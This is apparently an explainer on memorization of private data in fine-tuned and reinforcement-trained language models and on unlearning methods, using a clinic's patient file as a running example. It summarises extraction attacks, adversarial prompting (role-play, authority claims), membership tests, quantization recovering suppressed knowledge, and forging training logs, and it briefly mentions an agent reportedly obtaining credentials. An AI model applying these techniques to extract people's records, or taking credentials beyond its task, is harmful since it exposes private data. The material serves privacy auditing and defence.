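With a step size of 0.1 and *p* at 0.5, an input of 3 raises the weight by 0.15 and an input of −3 lowers it by 0.15. Each weight's update in a large model also combines a signal from the text with an error on the scored tokens. Because of the factor 1 − *p*, the update is close to zero once the model is nearly certain of the right reply.

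An update of this kind trains the model to respond to a text, not to produce it. If the input is a patient's row and the reply reminds her to fast before a blood test, her nine-digit identifier has no bearing on the reply, so training is unlikely to store it in the model's weights. A membership test might still succeed, because the model may have become slightly better at replying to that row than to similar ones.

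### Names that appeared only in the inputs

Szep, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, looked for personal names that were in the inputs but not in the replies. They fine-tuned models on synthetic financial documents to be classified by type, on 2,553 German pathology reports, and on 26,306 discharge letters from a Munich hospital, for which the model had to write the follow-up plan. They then gave the model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether it continued with the name. In a second version of the test, they added the name's first letter. For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, the results were:

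| Test | Names recovered before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Financial documents | 3,402 | 3,601 |
| Pathology reports | 0 | 0 |
| Discharge letters | 1 | 1 |
| Discharge letters, first letter given | 25 | 91 |

The rise from 25 to 91 is weaker evidence than it seems, because these figures count every occurrence of a name and four more runs with different random seeds gave only 29 to 36. The original model had produced 15 different names, presumably by guessing, since the letters were private, and none of the five runs recovered more than that. In the same test on other models, the count rose after fine-tuning in those with up to 3 billion weights and fell in those with 4 billion or more.

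The fine-tuned model did assign the names higher probabilities than the original model had. It may have learned the names, or only how such letters are written. Comparing them with names from letters kept out of training would have helped to show which. Names in the letterheads were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers made the training steps about ten times larger. The paper's training settings also don't mention a mask, so the program may have scored the inputs as well. If it did, even these small effects would overstate how much a model retains from masked text.

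### Quoting a secret that is in view

An agent often repeats what it has read, for example in a summary or a command, and the training program does score those tokens. *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an October 2026 study by OpenAI researchers, tested whether a model retains a secret that it learns to quote. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, to classify messages from bank customers. Among the 10,003 training examples they planted canaries, each with a customer's name and a random four-digit code that the reply had to repeat. In one version the code was visible in the message, and in the other it was blanked out. They ran a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also processes images, with longer codes in screenshots. For the test, they hid the code and measured its exposure:

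| Model | Median exposure, code visible in training | Median exposure, code hidden in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | under 1.2 bits after 64 appearances | 13.29 bits, the maximum, by 16 appearances |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.39 bits after 128 appearances | 14.29 bits, the maximum, by 4 appearances |

A model that had learned nothing would have a median exposure of about 1 bit, so quoting a visible code left almost no measurable trace. Training had taught the models to copy: when the researchers put a different code in the input, GPT-OSS-20B copied the new one every time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 91.2% of the time. This fits the single-weight example, because a model that can copy a code is already nearly certain of the next digit, so 1 − *p* is close to zero.

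Disguised codes gave results in between. When the screenshot showed the code with its characters shifted four places and reversed in blocks of eight, median exposure reached 8.76 bits after four appearances. An agent that decodes or converts a record may therefore retain more of it than one that copies it. Long sessions could cause a similar problem if the training program shortens them to fit by dropping the page the agent read but keeping the later output that quotes it. The model would then have to learn the secret without seeing its source.

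The researchers warn that low exposure is not a general guarantee of privacy. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a fixed reply, and did not try adversarial prompts.

### Measurements from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the main way of training agents, has no fixed reply. A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares several scored attempts at the same task by computing an advantage for each:

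advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The training program raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. It usually masks the task description and tool outputs. If one attempt in four succeeds, its advantage is 1.73 and that of each failed attempt is −0.58. If the successful attempt quoted a patient's identifier, the update makes that identifier more likely in that context. If all four attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the model.

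The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) found little research on memorization in reinforcement learning. The most direct measurements show little memorization. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024), Pappu, Porter and colleagues trained a Google model with 1.8 billion weights on synthetic programs. After 70 passes of reinforcement learning, it had memorized fewer than 0.5% of the prompts, and a larger model memorized fewer than 1%. The rate was highest when the researchers weakened the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point.

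They also compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. The model memorized 17.6% of the examples when fine-tuned on them, but 0.9% when the full examples were used only to train the reward model, a second model that scores the first model's attempts. Reinforcement learning did not reliably remove what the model had already memorized. Of 319 examples memorized in earlier fine-tuning, between 43% and 47% were still memorized after reinforcement learning.

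Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found evidence that data a model only read can leave a trace. They prompted Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics questions, with only the text that normally comes before a user's question. It produced some of the training questions word for word. The probability of some questions had risen from about one in 100 billion before reinforcement learning to one in 100,000 afterwards. At that probability, an attacker would still need about 69,000 queries for an even chance of seeing a given question.

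The researchers call this counterintuitive and don't know what causes it. The original model may have memorized some of the questions from the web, which could explain the repetition but not a millionfold rise. Part of the rise could come from the model learning the general style of the questions. The comparison can't rule this out because it did not include similar questions left out of training. Even so, the rise is too large to dismiss, and an auditor shouldn't assume that masked prompts leave no trace.

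Detecting that a model trained on a prompt is easier than extracting the prompt. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics questions. They measured how much more often the model solved each question and how far its answers shifted. This test had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.84 and detected 7% to 15% of the training questions at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Tests based on loss did little better than guessing. Detection worked best on questions the model learned to solve during training and barely worked on those it could already solve. Some runs made as many as 60 passes through the questions, so a file that an agent opened once would be much harder to detect.

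*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) ran the test closest to the agent incidents, planting text in private documents that a model could read during reinforcement learning. A search for the planted text scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing. With 30 cases per condition and a margin of error that reaches 0.658, the experiment is too small to support the paper's conclusion that this kind of training doesn't cause word-for-word memorization of documents. That conclusion also conflicts with what Barbero and colleagues found for prompts. However, the study could detect documents through changes in behaviour that the reward had reinforced.

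### Whether a reward can carry a secret

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025), an article on fine-tuning, gives a theoretical argument that seems to explain why reinforcement learning retains so little. In ordinary training, every token provides information. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, a whole attempt may run to thousands of tokens and end in a single score, which carries at most 1 bit if it is pass or fail.

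Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt teaches at most one bit, the whole run could teach the model at most about 320,000 bits. Training about 3 million added weights worked as well as adjusting all 8 billion of the model's weights, as the argument predicts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, was trained on 5.3 million attempts, so by the same count it could learn at most 5.3 million bits.

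If this limit applied to everything a model reads, it would be a very useful upper bound. An agent would need at least 30 episodes to retain a patient's 29.9-bit identifier, so opening the clinic's file once would be harmless.

The proof covers less than that. It writes the update from one episode as a product:

update = (direction that makes the attempt's text more likely) × advantage

The proof concerns how much the update reveals about the reward function, the unknown rule that decides which attempts score well. Given the model and its training history, the direction reveals nothing about that rule, so the update carries information about the rule only through the advantage. But the direction depends on every token of the attempt and on everything the model had read when it wrote the attempt. The proof doesn't limit how much information about those texts gets into the weights.

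Suppose the developer gives every attempt a reward of 1 and uses that reward as the advantage, without subtracting the average. The reward then carries no information, but each update is the same as ordinary training on what the model wrote. If the model wrote a patient's nine-digit identifier, one update can make all nine digits more likely.

In the mathematics experiments, the model received almost no new information from outside except the question and the score. An agent also receives web pages and files. The limit still protects a secret that affects only the score, such as a confidential figure that a program uses to check answers but never shows to the model. Even this protection depends on the training method. In on-policy distillation, a model writes its own answers but receives feedback on every token, and *Leaky Students* (2026) detected training records from new answers by models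 trained this way.

A better reason to expect little retention of text that an agent quotes, from the canary study, is that copying leaves the model little to learn. The same factor, 1 − *p*, tends to shrink the updates in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on retention. A developer can add such a limit by clipping the combined gradient from all attempts at one prompt and adding noise, as *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes. The guarantee covers one prompt, so it is weaker for a file that agents open under many prompts.

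### Transcripts that become training data

A company can also save its agents' sessions and train another model on them, for instance by fine-tuning it to imitate the successful ones. If the training program masks all tool outputs, this resembles the experiment with visible codes. The confidential file becomes ordinary training text, like the clinic's, if the program doesn't mask them or if the transcript ends up in a pretraining collection, where developers normally train the model to predict every token.

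A later model can also pick up training data from an earlier model's outputs. Barbero and colleagues used a model trained by reinforcement learning to generate 57,000 questions, then trained a new model on them. The new model did about as well on four mathematics tests as the model trained on the real questions. A company that discards the affected sessions but keeps training new models on the affected model's outputs may therefore pass on some of the data.

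### What the developer should check

The developer should first match the affected sessions against the batches that updated the weights. Evaluation sessions can be excluded unless someone reused their transcripts for training. GRPO groups in which every attempt received the same score can also be excluded if the program applied no other penalty. For the remaining sessions, the developer needs to know how many times the program used each one and how many other sessions opened the same file.

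The developer next needs to establish which tokens the program scored. They can do this by running the affected sessions through the same formatting code again and printing the scored tokens, along with any text the program cut to save space. A written policy of masking tool results isn't enough, because an error in the formatting code can shift the mask.

Then the developer should search everything the model wrote, including its hidden reasoning and the commands it sent, for the record. This search is especially important in the Medicare incident, where OpenAI's agent reportedly obtained credentials, because a password that an agent types into a login form is part of its output. The search should cover encoded and partial copies, and the developer should note whether each attempt had a positive or negative advantage. For any secret it finds, the developer can measure exposure with the source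 hidden, in the copies of the model saved just before the first affected update and after the last.

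## Removing data by retraining, and what that does to other records

If the audit finds that the clinic's model retains patients' identifiers, the company must decide how to remove them. The strictest view is that only a model retrained without the records is free of them. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues require that training on a record and then deleting it give the same distribution of models as never having trained on it. Differential privacy doesn't meet this standard unless ε is zero, because any larger value allows the record some influence.

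The case for retraining from scratch is that each training step starts from the weights the previous step left. If a patient's row shifted the weights at step 100, the program computed every later gradient at slightly different weights, even for records unrelated to her. Subtracting the row's own updates would leave these indirect effects in place, and nobody has an efficient way to calculate them for a large model.

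Rebuilding is affordable for a fine-tuning run like the clinic's but rarely for pretraining, so most research on exact removal is about getting the same result with less retraining.

### Going back to a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. If the company has one from before the first affected batch, it can restart training from there. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tested whether this can remove records exactly. During training, a program logged the records in each batch, the random seed and the step size. To delete records, it loaded the checkpoint and repeated the logged steps, replacing each deleted record with a blank that had no effect on training. On a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, two separate runs of this procedure produced identical weights, bit for bit, even though one used a data store that no longer contained the deleted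 records.

The tests ran on a single graphics processor, and exact repetition is harder on the thousands of processors that train a leading model. The company also can't use this method on a finished run unless it kept the logs during training. Along with the weights, it has to restore the running averages of past gradients that most training programs store, because these averages influence later steps.

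How much a rollback saves depends on when the deleted records first appeared. If *m* records are at random positions in a single pass through the data, the share of training that the company has to repeat is, on average, about:

share to repeat = m / (m + 1)

When the records to be deleted are scattered at random through a single pass, a rollback repeats on average 50% of the run for one record, 95.2% for 20 and 99.9% for 1,000. If the training program shuffled the clinic's rows among other examples, a rollback would save almost no training time. Training for several passes increases the share that must be repeated, because every record appears in the first pass. With five passes, deleting a single record means repeating about 90% of the run. When Abdullah X deleted a random 5% of the records from the larger Pythia's training, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original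 run. Rollback works best for data that arrived late and all together, such as files that agents opened in the last week of a training run.

The phrase "the model trained without the record" is also ambiguous. On a smaller Pythia model, Abdullah X compared leaving blanks where records had been removed with closing the gaps, which moves the remaining records into different batches. Although both methods used the same remaining records, they produced different weights in all four tests. Either model is a reasonable response to a deletion request, but a company that wants an outsider to check its work has to specify in advance which one it will build.

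### What comes back after a rollback

A rollback fails if retraining on the rest of the data brings the record back. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues deleted passages and retrained, and found that near-copies can have this effect. If the log lists patients by their nine-digit identifiers, it also keeps a copy of the numbers the company is trying to remove.

Text that the affected model generated is harder to trace. Suppose the company had used the clinic's model to write 10,000 practice conversations, then added them to its fine-tuning data before it discovered the mistake. If it rolled back and retrained without the folder but kept the conversations, the new model would be trained on anything that had leaked into them. A search of the conversations could find complete identifiers, but not a slight tendency to associate certain patients with a diagnosis. Barbero and colleagues' experiment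 with generated questions showed that such text can retain much of what was useful in its source, though it didn't measure how many individual records carry over.

Distillation, training one model to imitate another's outputs, creates a similar problem. The second model has its own weights, so rolling back the first doesn't change it. The company needs a list of every dataset that contains the affected model's output and every model trained on any of those datasets. A checkpoint of one of those models is safe only if it was saved before the model first trained on the affected output.

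### Splitting the training data

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a training method that prepares for deletions, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each in isolation, and combines the models' outputs by vote. With 20 shards, deleting one record means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice. Retraining can then start from the copy saved just before the slice that contained the record, which cuts the average retraining time by up to another third.

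The advantage shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If *K* deleted records are spread at random over *S* shards, the expected share of shards to retrain is:

share = 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

With 20 shards, deleting one record means retraining 5% of them, deleting 20 records means retraining 64% on average, and deleting 60 means retraining 95%. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding no longer reduces retraining once deletion requests exceed about three times the number of shards. Deleting the clinic's 1,000 rows would therefore mean retraining everything, unless the company had kept each client's folder in a single shard.

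Their tests used 20 shards with 50 slices each:

| Task | Records deleted | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying shoppers by their purchases | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| Reading house numbers in photographs | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| Recognising 1,000 kinds of object | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

The last task lost the most accuracy because each model saw too few examples of each kind of object. An answer on that task counted as correct if the right object was among the model's top five guesses. Starting every model from one already trained on public images reduced the loss, which was about 4 points on a task with 100 categories and the data split into ten shards. But this method can't delete anything from the public images, since all the models share them.

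Sharding also reduces accuracy only slightly on simple text tasks. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026), a small model that classified film reviews as positive or negative lost about 2 points of accuracy when the number of shards rose from 5 to 200.

Sharding is much less suitable for a chatbot. Every sub-model has to process every question, so the computation needed to run the system multiplies with the number of shards, as *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) points out. Twenty models with 8 billion weights each would need 20 times the computation for each answer, and saving 50 slices of each would take 16 terabytes. Using fewer shards reduces the computation and storage but increases the retraining needed for each deletion. The review *SoK* (2026) considers this trade-off fundamental to the method. *Digital Forgetting in Large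 Language Models* (2024) notes that sharding also prevents a model from learning patterns that appear only across the full dataset. Much of a large language model's usefulness comes from such patterns.

A developer could avoid the running costs by merging the weights of separately fine-tuned models into one model. But the merged model usually gets worse as more models are combined, according to *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025).

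### Modules that a developer can remove

More recent designs use one shared model but keep what is specific to each data source in a removable part. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model of 7 billion weights trained on public text. Each data owner copies some of its layers and trains the copy, called a module, on private data, while the public model stays frozen. A component called a router then selects which modules process each token. Because the owners train separately, removing a module removes everything that depended on its data.

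The system with seven modules averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. A smaller version with three modules scored 47.8. A model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much. Removing the news module made the system worse at writing news but hardly affected anything else.

Shi and colleagues also ran an extraction test on 10,000 documents from the mathematics data. The system reproduced 0.7% of them with the mathematics module included. The public model, which was not trained on them, reproduced 0.1%, apparently because some openings have an obvious continuation. An optional last step slightly weakens the guarantee because it tunes the router on public documents chosen for their resemblance to the private ones. That choice could leave a faint trace of the private data after the module is removed.

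These modules are large, and deleting one removes everything in it. They also help only if the confidential data went into a module. If somebody had copied the clinic's folder into the public text by mistake, there would be no module to remove.

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) made the removable parts much smaller. They divided the neurons (small processing units) in some of the model's layers into 500 that are active for every document and a pool of 8,000, from which each source is assigned a random 100. Facts that appear in many documents accumulate in the shared neurons, while a fact from one source tends to settle in that source's neurons, where other documents interfere with it less. The developer deletes a source by switching off its neurons.

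Researchers trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, treating each as a separate source. When they switched off an article's neurons, the model lost most facts that appeared only there and kept those that other articles shared, much like a model retrained without the article. They also tested a second model that had trained on the Harry Potter books. With the books' neurons switched off, it relearned them no faster than a model that had never seen them. The design did not measurably reduce general ability, averaging 56.0% on four benchmarks against 55.5% for a standard model.

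This removal is only approximate, because every document also updates the shared neurons. Ghosal and colleagues found that slightly more information leaked into the shared neurons when the sources' own sets of neurons overlapped more. Switching neurons off also leaves the information in the weights, so anyone with a copy of the weights could switch the neurons back on. Setting them to zero would be permanent, but each neuron is also used for about 75,000 other articles. The developer has to define the sources before training, and the researchers haven't yet extended the method to fine-tuning data like the clinic's.

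### Removing some records exposes others

Even a perfect deletion can increase the risk to people whose records stay in the training data. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), using 50,000 small labelled images. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of the images and used the LiRA attack to measure how easy each image was to detect. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images and repeated the experiment with the rest.

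At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack originally detected 1.5% of all the images, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that were later kept. After the other images were removed, it detected 0.6% of those 45,000. The removal lowered the overall detection rate, but raised the rate for the remaining images about sixfold.

The most exposed images tend to be unusual. The researchers propose that when these are removed, images that had seemed ordinary beside them become the unusual ones. They ruled out chance because two independent sets of 100,000 models ranked the images almost identically, and they ruled out the smaller dataset because removing 5,000 images at random had no such effect. They also tested whether the removal had freed up memory for other images. It had not explained the effect, since the remaining images stayed exposed even after 5,000 stranger images replaced the ones removed.

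The effect is local. For ten of the images that became much easier to detect, removing 25 influential neighbours produced more than half the increase. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by requesting the deletion of records that resemble a target's. There is little scope for this in the clinic's rows, because one random identifier does not help a model predict another. It would be more likely with doctors' notes on two patients with the same rare disease, since deleting one patient's notes would leave the other's as the only ones of their kind.

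*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in language models. The researchers inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia passages, each address once, and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. They then sent the model 25,000 prompts, removed from the training data every address it produced, and fine-tuned the original model again. The new model produced addresses that the first had not. The same prompts stopped revealing new addresses only after four rounds.

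Random differences between training runs don't explain this, because five models retrained on the unchanged data revealed fewer addresses. The newly exposed addresses had a low loss in the first model, so they were probably already close to extractable. If the clinic's company found 12 identifiers by extraction and deleted only those rows, it could expose others. It should remove the whole file and then test the records that remain.

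Adding data can also expose people whose data was already in the training set. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models, the first on 10% of the addresses and each later one on 10% more than the one before. By prompting the models, they extracted 57 addresses from the one trained on half the addresses and 283 from the one trained on all of them. Every model was trained on the first 10%, yet the researchers extracted up to 7.5 times as many of those addresses after adding other people's.

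Some addresses that seemed safe became extractable later in the same training run, though the model never saw them again. The researchers call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorization they found. The cause was usually later text containing the same names, so training on one John's address could make another John's extractable. When they removed later text that shared names with the affected addresses, 167 of 177 cases disappeared. Passing an audit is therefore weak evidence that a model's next version is safe, and the company needs to retest old records after any further training.

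Retraining creates another risk by giving an attacker two models to compare. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu and Pang (2025) used signals from the old model to steer the new one towards the deleted data, and showed that this worked on a simulated set of medical diagnoses. An attacker who has the old model can already attack it directly, but the new one helps by serving as a nearly ideal reference model. The company can limit the risk by withdrawing the old version, but only if nobody has downloaded its weights.

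### Why weights can't prove a deletion

If the company announces that it has retrained without the file, the clinic can't confirm this by inspecting the new weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that training with a record and training without it can produce practically the same weights. The simplest case is a record with an exact duplicate, because using the duplicate in its place leaves the weights unchanged.

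The general case works because two different batches can have almost the same average gradient. For each training step that used the record, a dishonest company could search for a batch without it that moves the weights to nearly the same place, and log that batch instead. The log would then show a plausible training run that never used the record, even though the model was unchanged.

Thudi and colleagues tested this kind of forgery on individual training steps of a small network that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, a simple random search found substitute batches that produced weights only about a millionth off the true ones. Larger batches made forgery easier because their averages vary less. Even when the substitutes came from just 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the error stayed below one ten-thousandth. A checker normally has to tolerate small errors because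 the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, and a forgery's error can fall within that tolerance. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can verify a deletion only by checking the procedure that produced the model.

Forging a whole language-model training run would be much harder than forging single steps of a small network. It would be especially hard for a random nine-digit identifier, because no other record pushes the weights towards the same digits. The weights can also still be evidence against the company. If the supposedly retrained model has a loss of 2 bits on a patient's identifier, the company either didn't remove her record or missed a copy.

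The exact replay that Abdullah X tested would make forgery much harder. An outsider with a clean checkpoint, the log and the remaining data could repeat the run and require every bit to match, which would expose a batch that was only nearly equivalent. The outsider would still need proof that the checkpoint predates the confidential data. If the clinic's model started from a public base model released before anyone copied the folder, this would be easy to prove, and the fine-tuning run might be small enough for the clinic's own auditor to repeat.

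## Removing data without retraining

Approximate unlearning means adjusting a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen a record. Its main advantage is speed. When unwanted records are scattered through pretraining, even rolling back to a checkpoint usually means repeating most of the run, and more deletion requests would arrive before it finished. The old model would keep exposing people's data in the meantime. A little extra training could protect them much sooner.

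Supporters also argue that it may be enough to stop a model from disclosing a record, whatever remains in the weights. *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, an overview of the field, asks whether "pretending to unlearn, as humans often do" is sufficient. It could be for those who consider data retained only if it can be extracted. *Who's Harry Potter?*, by Eldan and Russinovich of Microsoft, made an early case for editing a finished model when a developer learns too late that some of the training data must be removed. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2025) warns of fundamental mismatches between the technical methods and what policymakers expect from them.

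### How the methods work

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards on the forget set, meaning the records that the company wants to remove:

new weight = old weight + (step size × slope)

Each step raises the loss on those records, but nothing tells the program when to stop. The factor 1 − *p* in each update, where *p* is the probability of the right token, grows as *p* falls, so the push gets stronger as the model forgets. It also damages everything else that depends on the same weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, cite a test in which gradient ascent alone cost a model nearly all its usefulness. The loss was 18% when the developers added a second term to protect the retain set, the data that the model should still know:

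total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is high when the model still predicts the unwanted records well. The retain loss is high when the model predicts the retain set badly, or when its predictions on that set differ from the original model's. The setting α balances the two losses.

The company also has to avoid raising the loss on the removed data too far. If gradient ascent pushes the loss on a patient's identifier to 60 bits, about twice that of a blind guess, an attacker can look for the number to which the model assigns an unusually low probability. The diagnosis is easier to infer because it has only two possible values. Suppose the company lowers the probability of "yes" for a sick patient to 1%, when a model trained without her record would give 10%. An insurer who notices that the probability is unusually low can guess that the company suppressed a "yes".

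Negative preference optimization (NPO) limits the damage by comparing the model with a frozen copy of the original. Let *r* be the record's current probability divided by its probability under the frozen copy. NPO in effect multiplies each gradient ascent step by:

multiplier = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

With β set to 1, the multiplier starts at 1, falls to 0.18 when the record is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.002 when it is a thousandth as likely. The push therefore fades once the model has mostly stopped producing the record. The SimNPO variant doesn't use the frozen copy. Another variant, AltPO, also rewards plausible alternative answers, so that the model gives a sensible reply instead of gibberish.

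Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The developer picks a layer and a random direction *u*, then trains the model to reduce:

|activations on forget set − c × u|² + α × |activations on retain set − original activations|²

The first term replaces the useful signal with a meaningless one of size *c* whenever the model processes text like the forget set, so the later layers get no useful input. The second term keeps the model's processing of other text unchanged.

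Other methods don't change the model's weights. A developer can add hidden text to each prompt, with examples that steer the model away from the unwanted answers. A developer can also use an output filter, a separate program that blocks any answer that matches a forbidden text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has such a filter, which returns an empty answer and the title of the book it matched. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, infer that Google keeps copies of those books for comparison.

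The clinic's company would face the same problem, since filtering out the identifiers requires a list of them, which the company promised to delete. Storing only hashes (scrambled fingerprints) of the numbers would hardly help, because a computer can hash all billion nine-digit numbers in minutes and look for matches. The company would have to scramble the numbers with a secret key and keep that key safe. Even then, a filter that looks for nine digits can miss a number spelled out in words, and no filter can tell from the word "yes" alone that an answer reveals a diagnosis.

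### Scoring a model against one that never saw the data

Researchers usually judge these methods by how closely the resulting model resembles one retrained without the forget set. TOFU, a widely used test, makes this comparison practical by using 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each. The tester fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 question-answer pairs, then applies an unlearning method to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For comparison, the tester fine-tunes a second model on only the remaining authors.

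For each question about a forgotten author, the tester then divides the probability the model gives to wrong answers by the probability it gives to a reworded right answer. TOFU's main score, forget quality, comes from a statistical test of whether these ratios look the same in both models. A score near 1 means the test found no difference. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports a score of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a Llama 3 model that had unlearned nothing.

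A high score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test can easily miss a few answers that the model still retains. When the tester removes two authors, the test has only 40 questions, and the distributions of the two sets of ratios must differ by about 30 percentage points at some point for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

MUSE, a benchmark built on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, separately tests whether the model can continue the forgotten text word for word, whether it can answer questions about the text, whether a membership attack works better or worse than on the retrained model, and how useful the model remains. Results can differ greatly between these tests. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) reports that its own method reduced word-for-word recall of the news articles to the retrained model's level while keeping 91% of the original model's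 usefulness. On questions about the articles, no method both reached the retrained model's level and kept more than two-thirds of the original model's usefulness.

### Recovering facts by prompting

These scores come from straightforward questions. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tried harder ones. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU and applied four unlearning methods to two of the invented authors. A second model then wrote prompts to draw out the forgotten answers, using eight styles such as role-play, claims of authority and multiple choice, and revised the prompts that failed. A third model graded each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the answer it revealed, and any grade above 0.2 counted as a successful extraction.

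| Method | Forget quality | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

Microsoft publicised the study on November 30, 2026. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) distinguishes information that looks forgotten from information that resists recovery. The headline figure of 84.3% applies only to RMU on one small model, and comes from 320 attacks, eight for each of 40 questions. The attackers used only prompts, not the weights.

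The figure is probably too high. A person checked ten of the replies and found that the grader had misjudged three, including two wrong answers that it had counted as successes. In one of those two, the RMU model described an invented novelist as an expert in computer programming. The study also did not run the same attacks on a model that had never trained on the two authors, which would have been the most useful comparison. One "recovered" fact was that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from the name.

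Guessing can't explain everything, though. The NPO model, which had a forget quality of 0.919, reproduced word for word a long sentence about how a father's artistic skills and a mother's knowledge of sociology had shaped one author's style. The model had therefore retained at least some of the information.

Methods that only changed the prompt did badly even on the straightforward questions. With hidden examples in the prompt, forget quality fell from 0.405 when the model had to forget two authors to 0.006 when it had to forget twenty. Gupta and colleagues therefore did not attack these methods.

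Translation alone revealed little. When the questions were put into seven other languages, 2.95% of replies counted as leaks. But the test detected leaks by counting overlapping words, so it may have missed correct answers in other scripts. It recorded no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* found that forgetting often carries over between closely related languages but can weaken substantially across others. A company whose patients speak several languages should test in all of them.

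### What rounding the weights brings back

Developers often store each weight with fewer bits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. This is called quantization, and it amounts to rounding:

rounded weight = Δ × round(weight / Δ), where Δ = largest weight / 2^(N − 1)

Here *N* is the number of bits. If the largest weight in a group is 1 and *N* is 4, Δ is 0.125. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 0.300 to 0.301. Both values round to 0.25, so the rounding undoes the change. With 8 bits, Δ is about 0.008, and the two values round to different numbers.

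Unlearning usually makes changes about this small, because larger ones would damage the model. MUSE's tests used training steps about a thirtieth of the size that Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. Zhang and colleagues found that models unlearned with a retain term kept, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. In one case, knowledge of the Harry Potter books rose from 13% to about 89%. Larger steps, confined to the parts of the model most involved in the data being removed, reduced the problem, but the results depended heavily on the settings.

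Rounding added no information about the books, so this is unusually clear evidence that the information had stayed in the weights. The clinic's company could cause the same effect by accident if it tested the full-precision model and then served a rounded one to save money.

### Looking inside the model

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied models that had unlearned cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, some of the 23 models scored about 25% on four-option questions, no better than guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers, rather than to the letters A to D. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still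 ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

In several of the models, which each had about 460,000 neurons, resetting a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Some unlearning methods seemed to have created a switch that scrambled the model's calculations whenever the input was about cybersecurity. With others, including gradient ascent and NPO, the model appeared to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the last layer.

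*Erase or Hide?* (2025) explains why such suppression is fragile. Unlearning often recruits new neurons to block an answer but leaves intact the neurons that encode it. If later training disrupts the blocking neurons, the answer can return.

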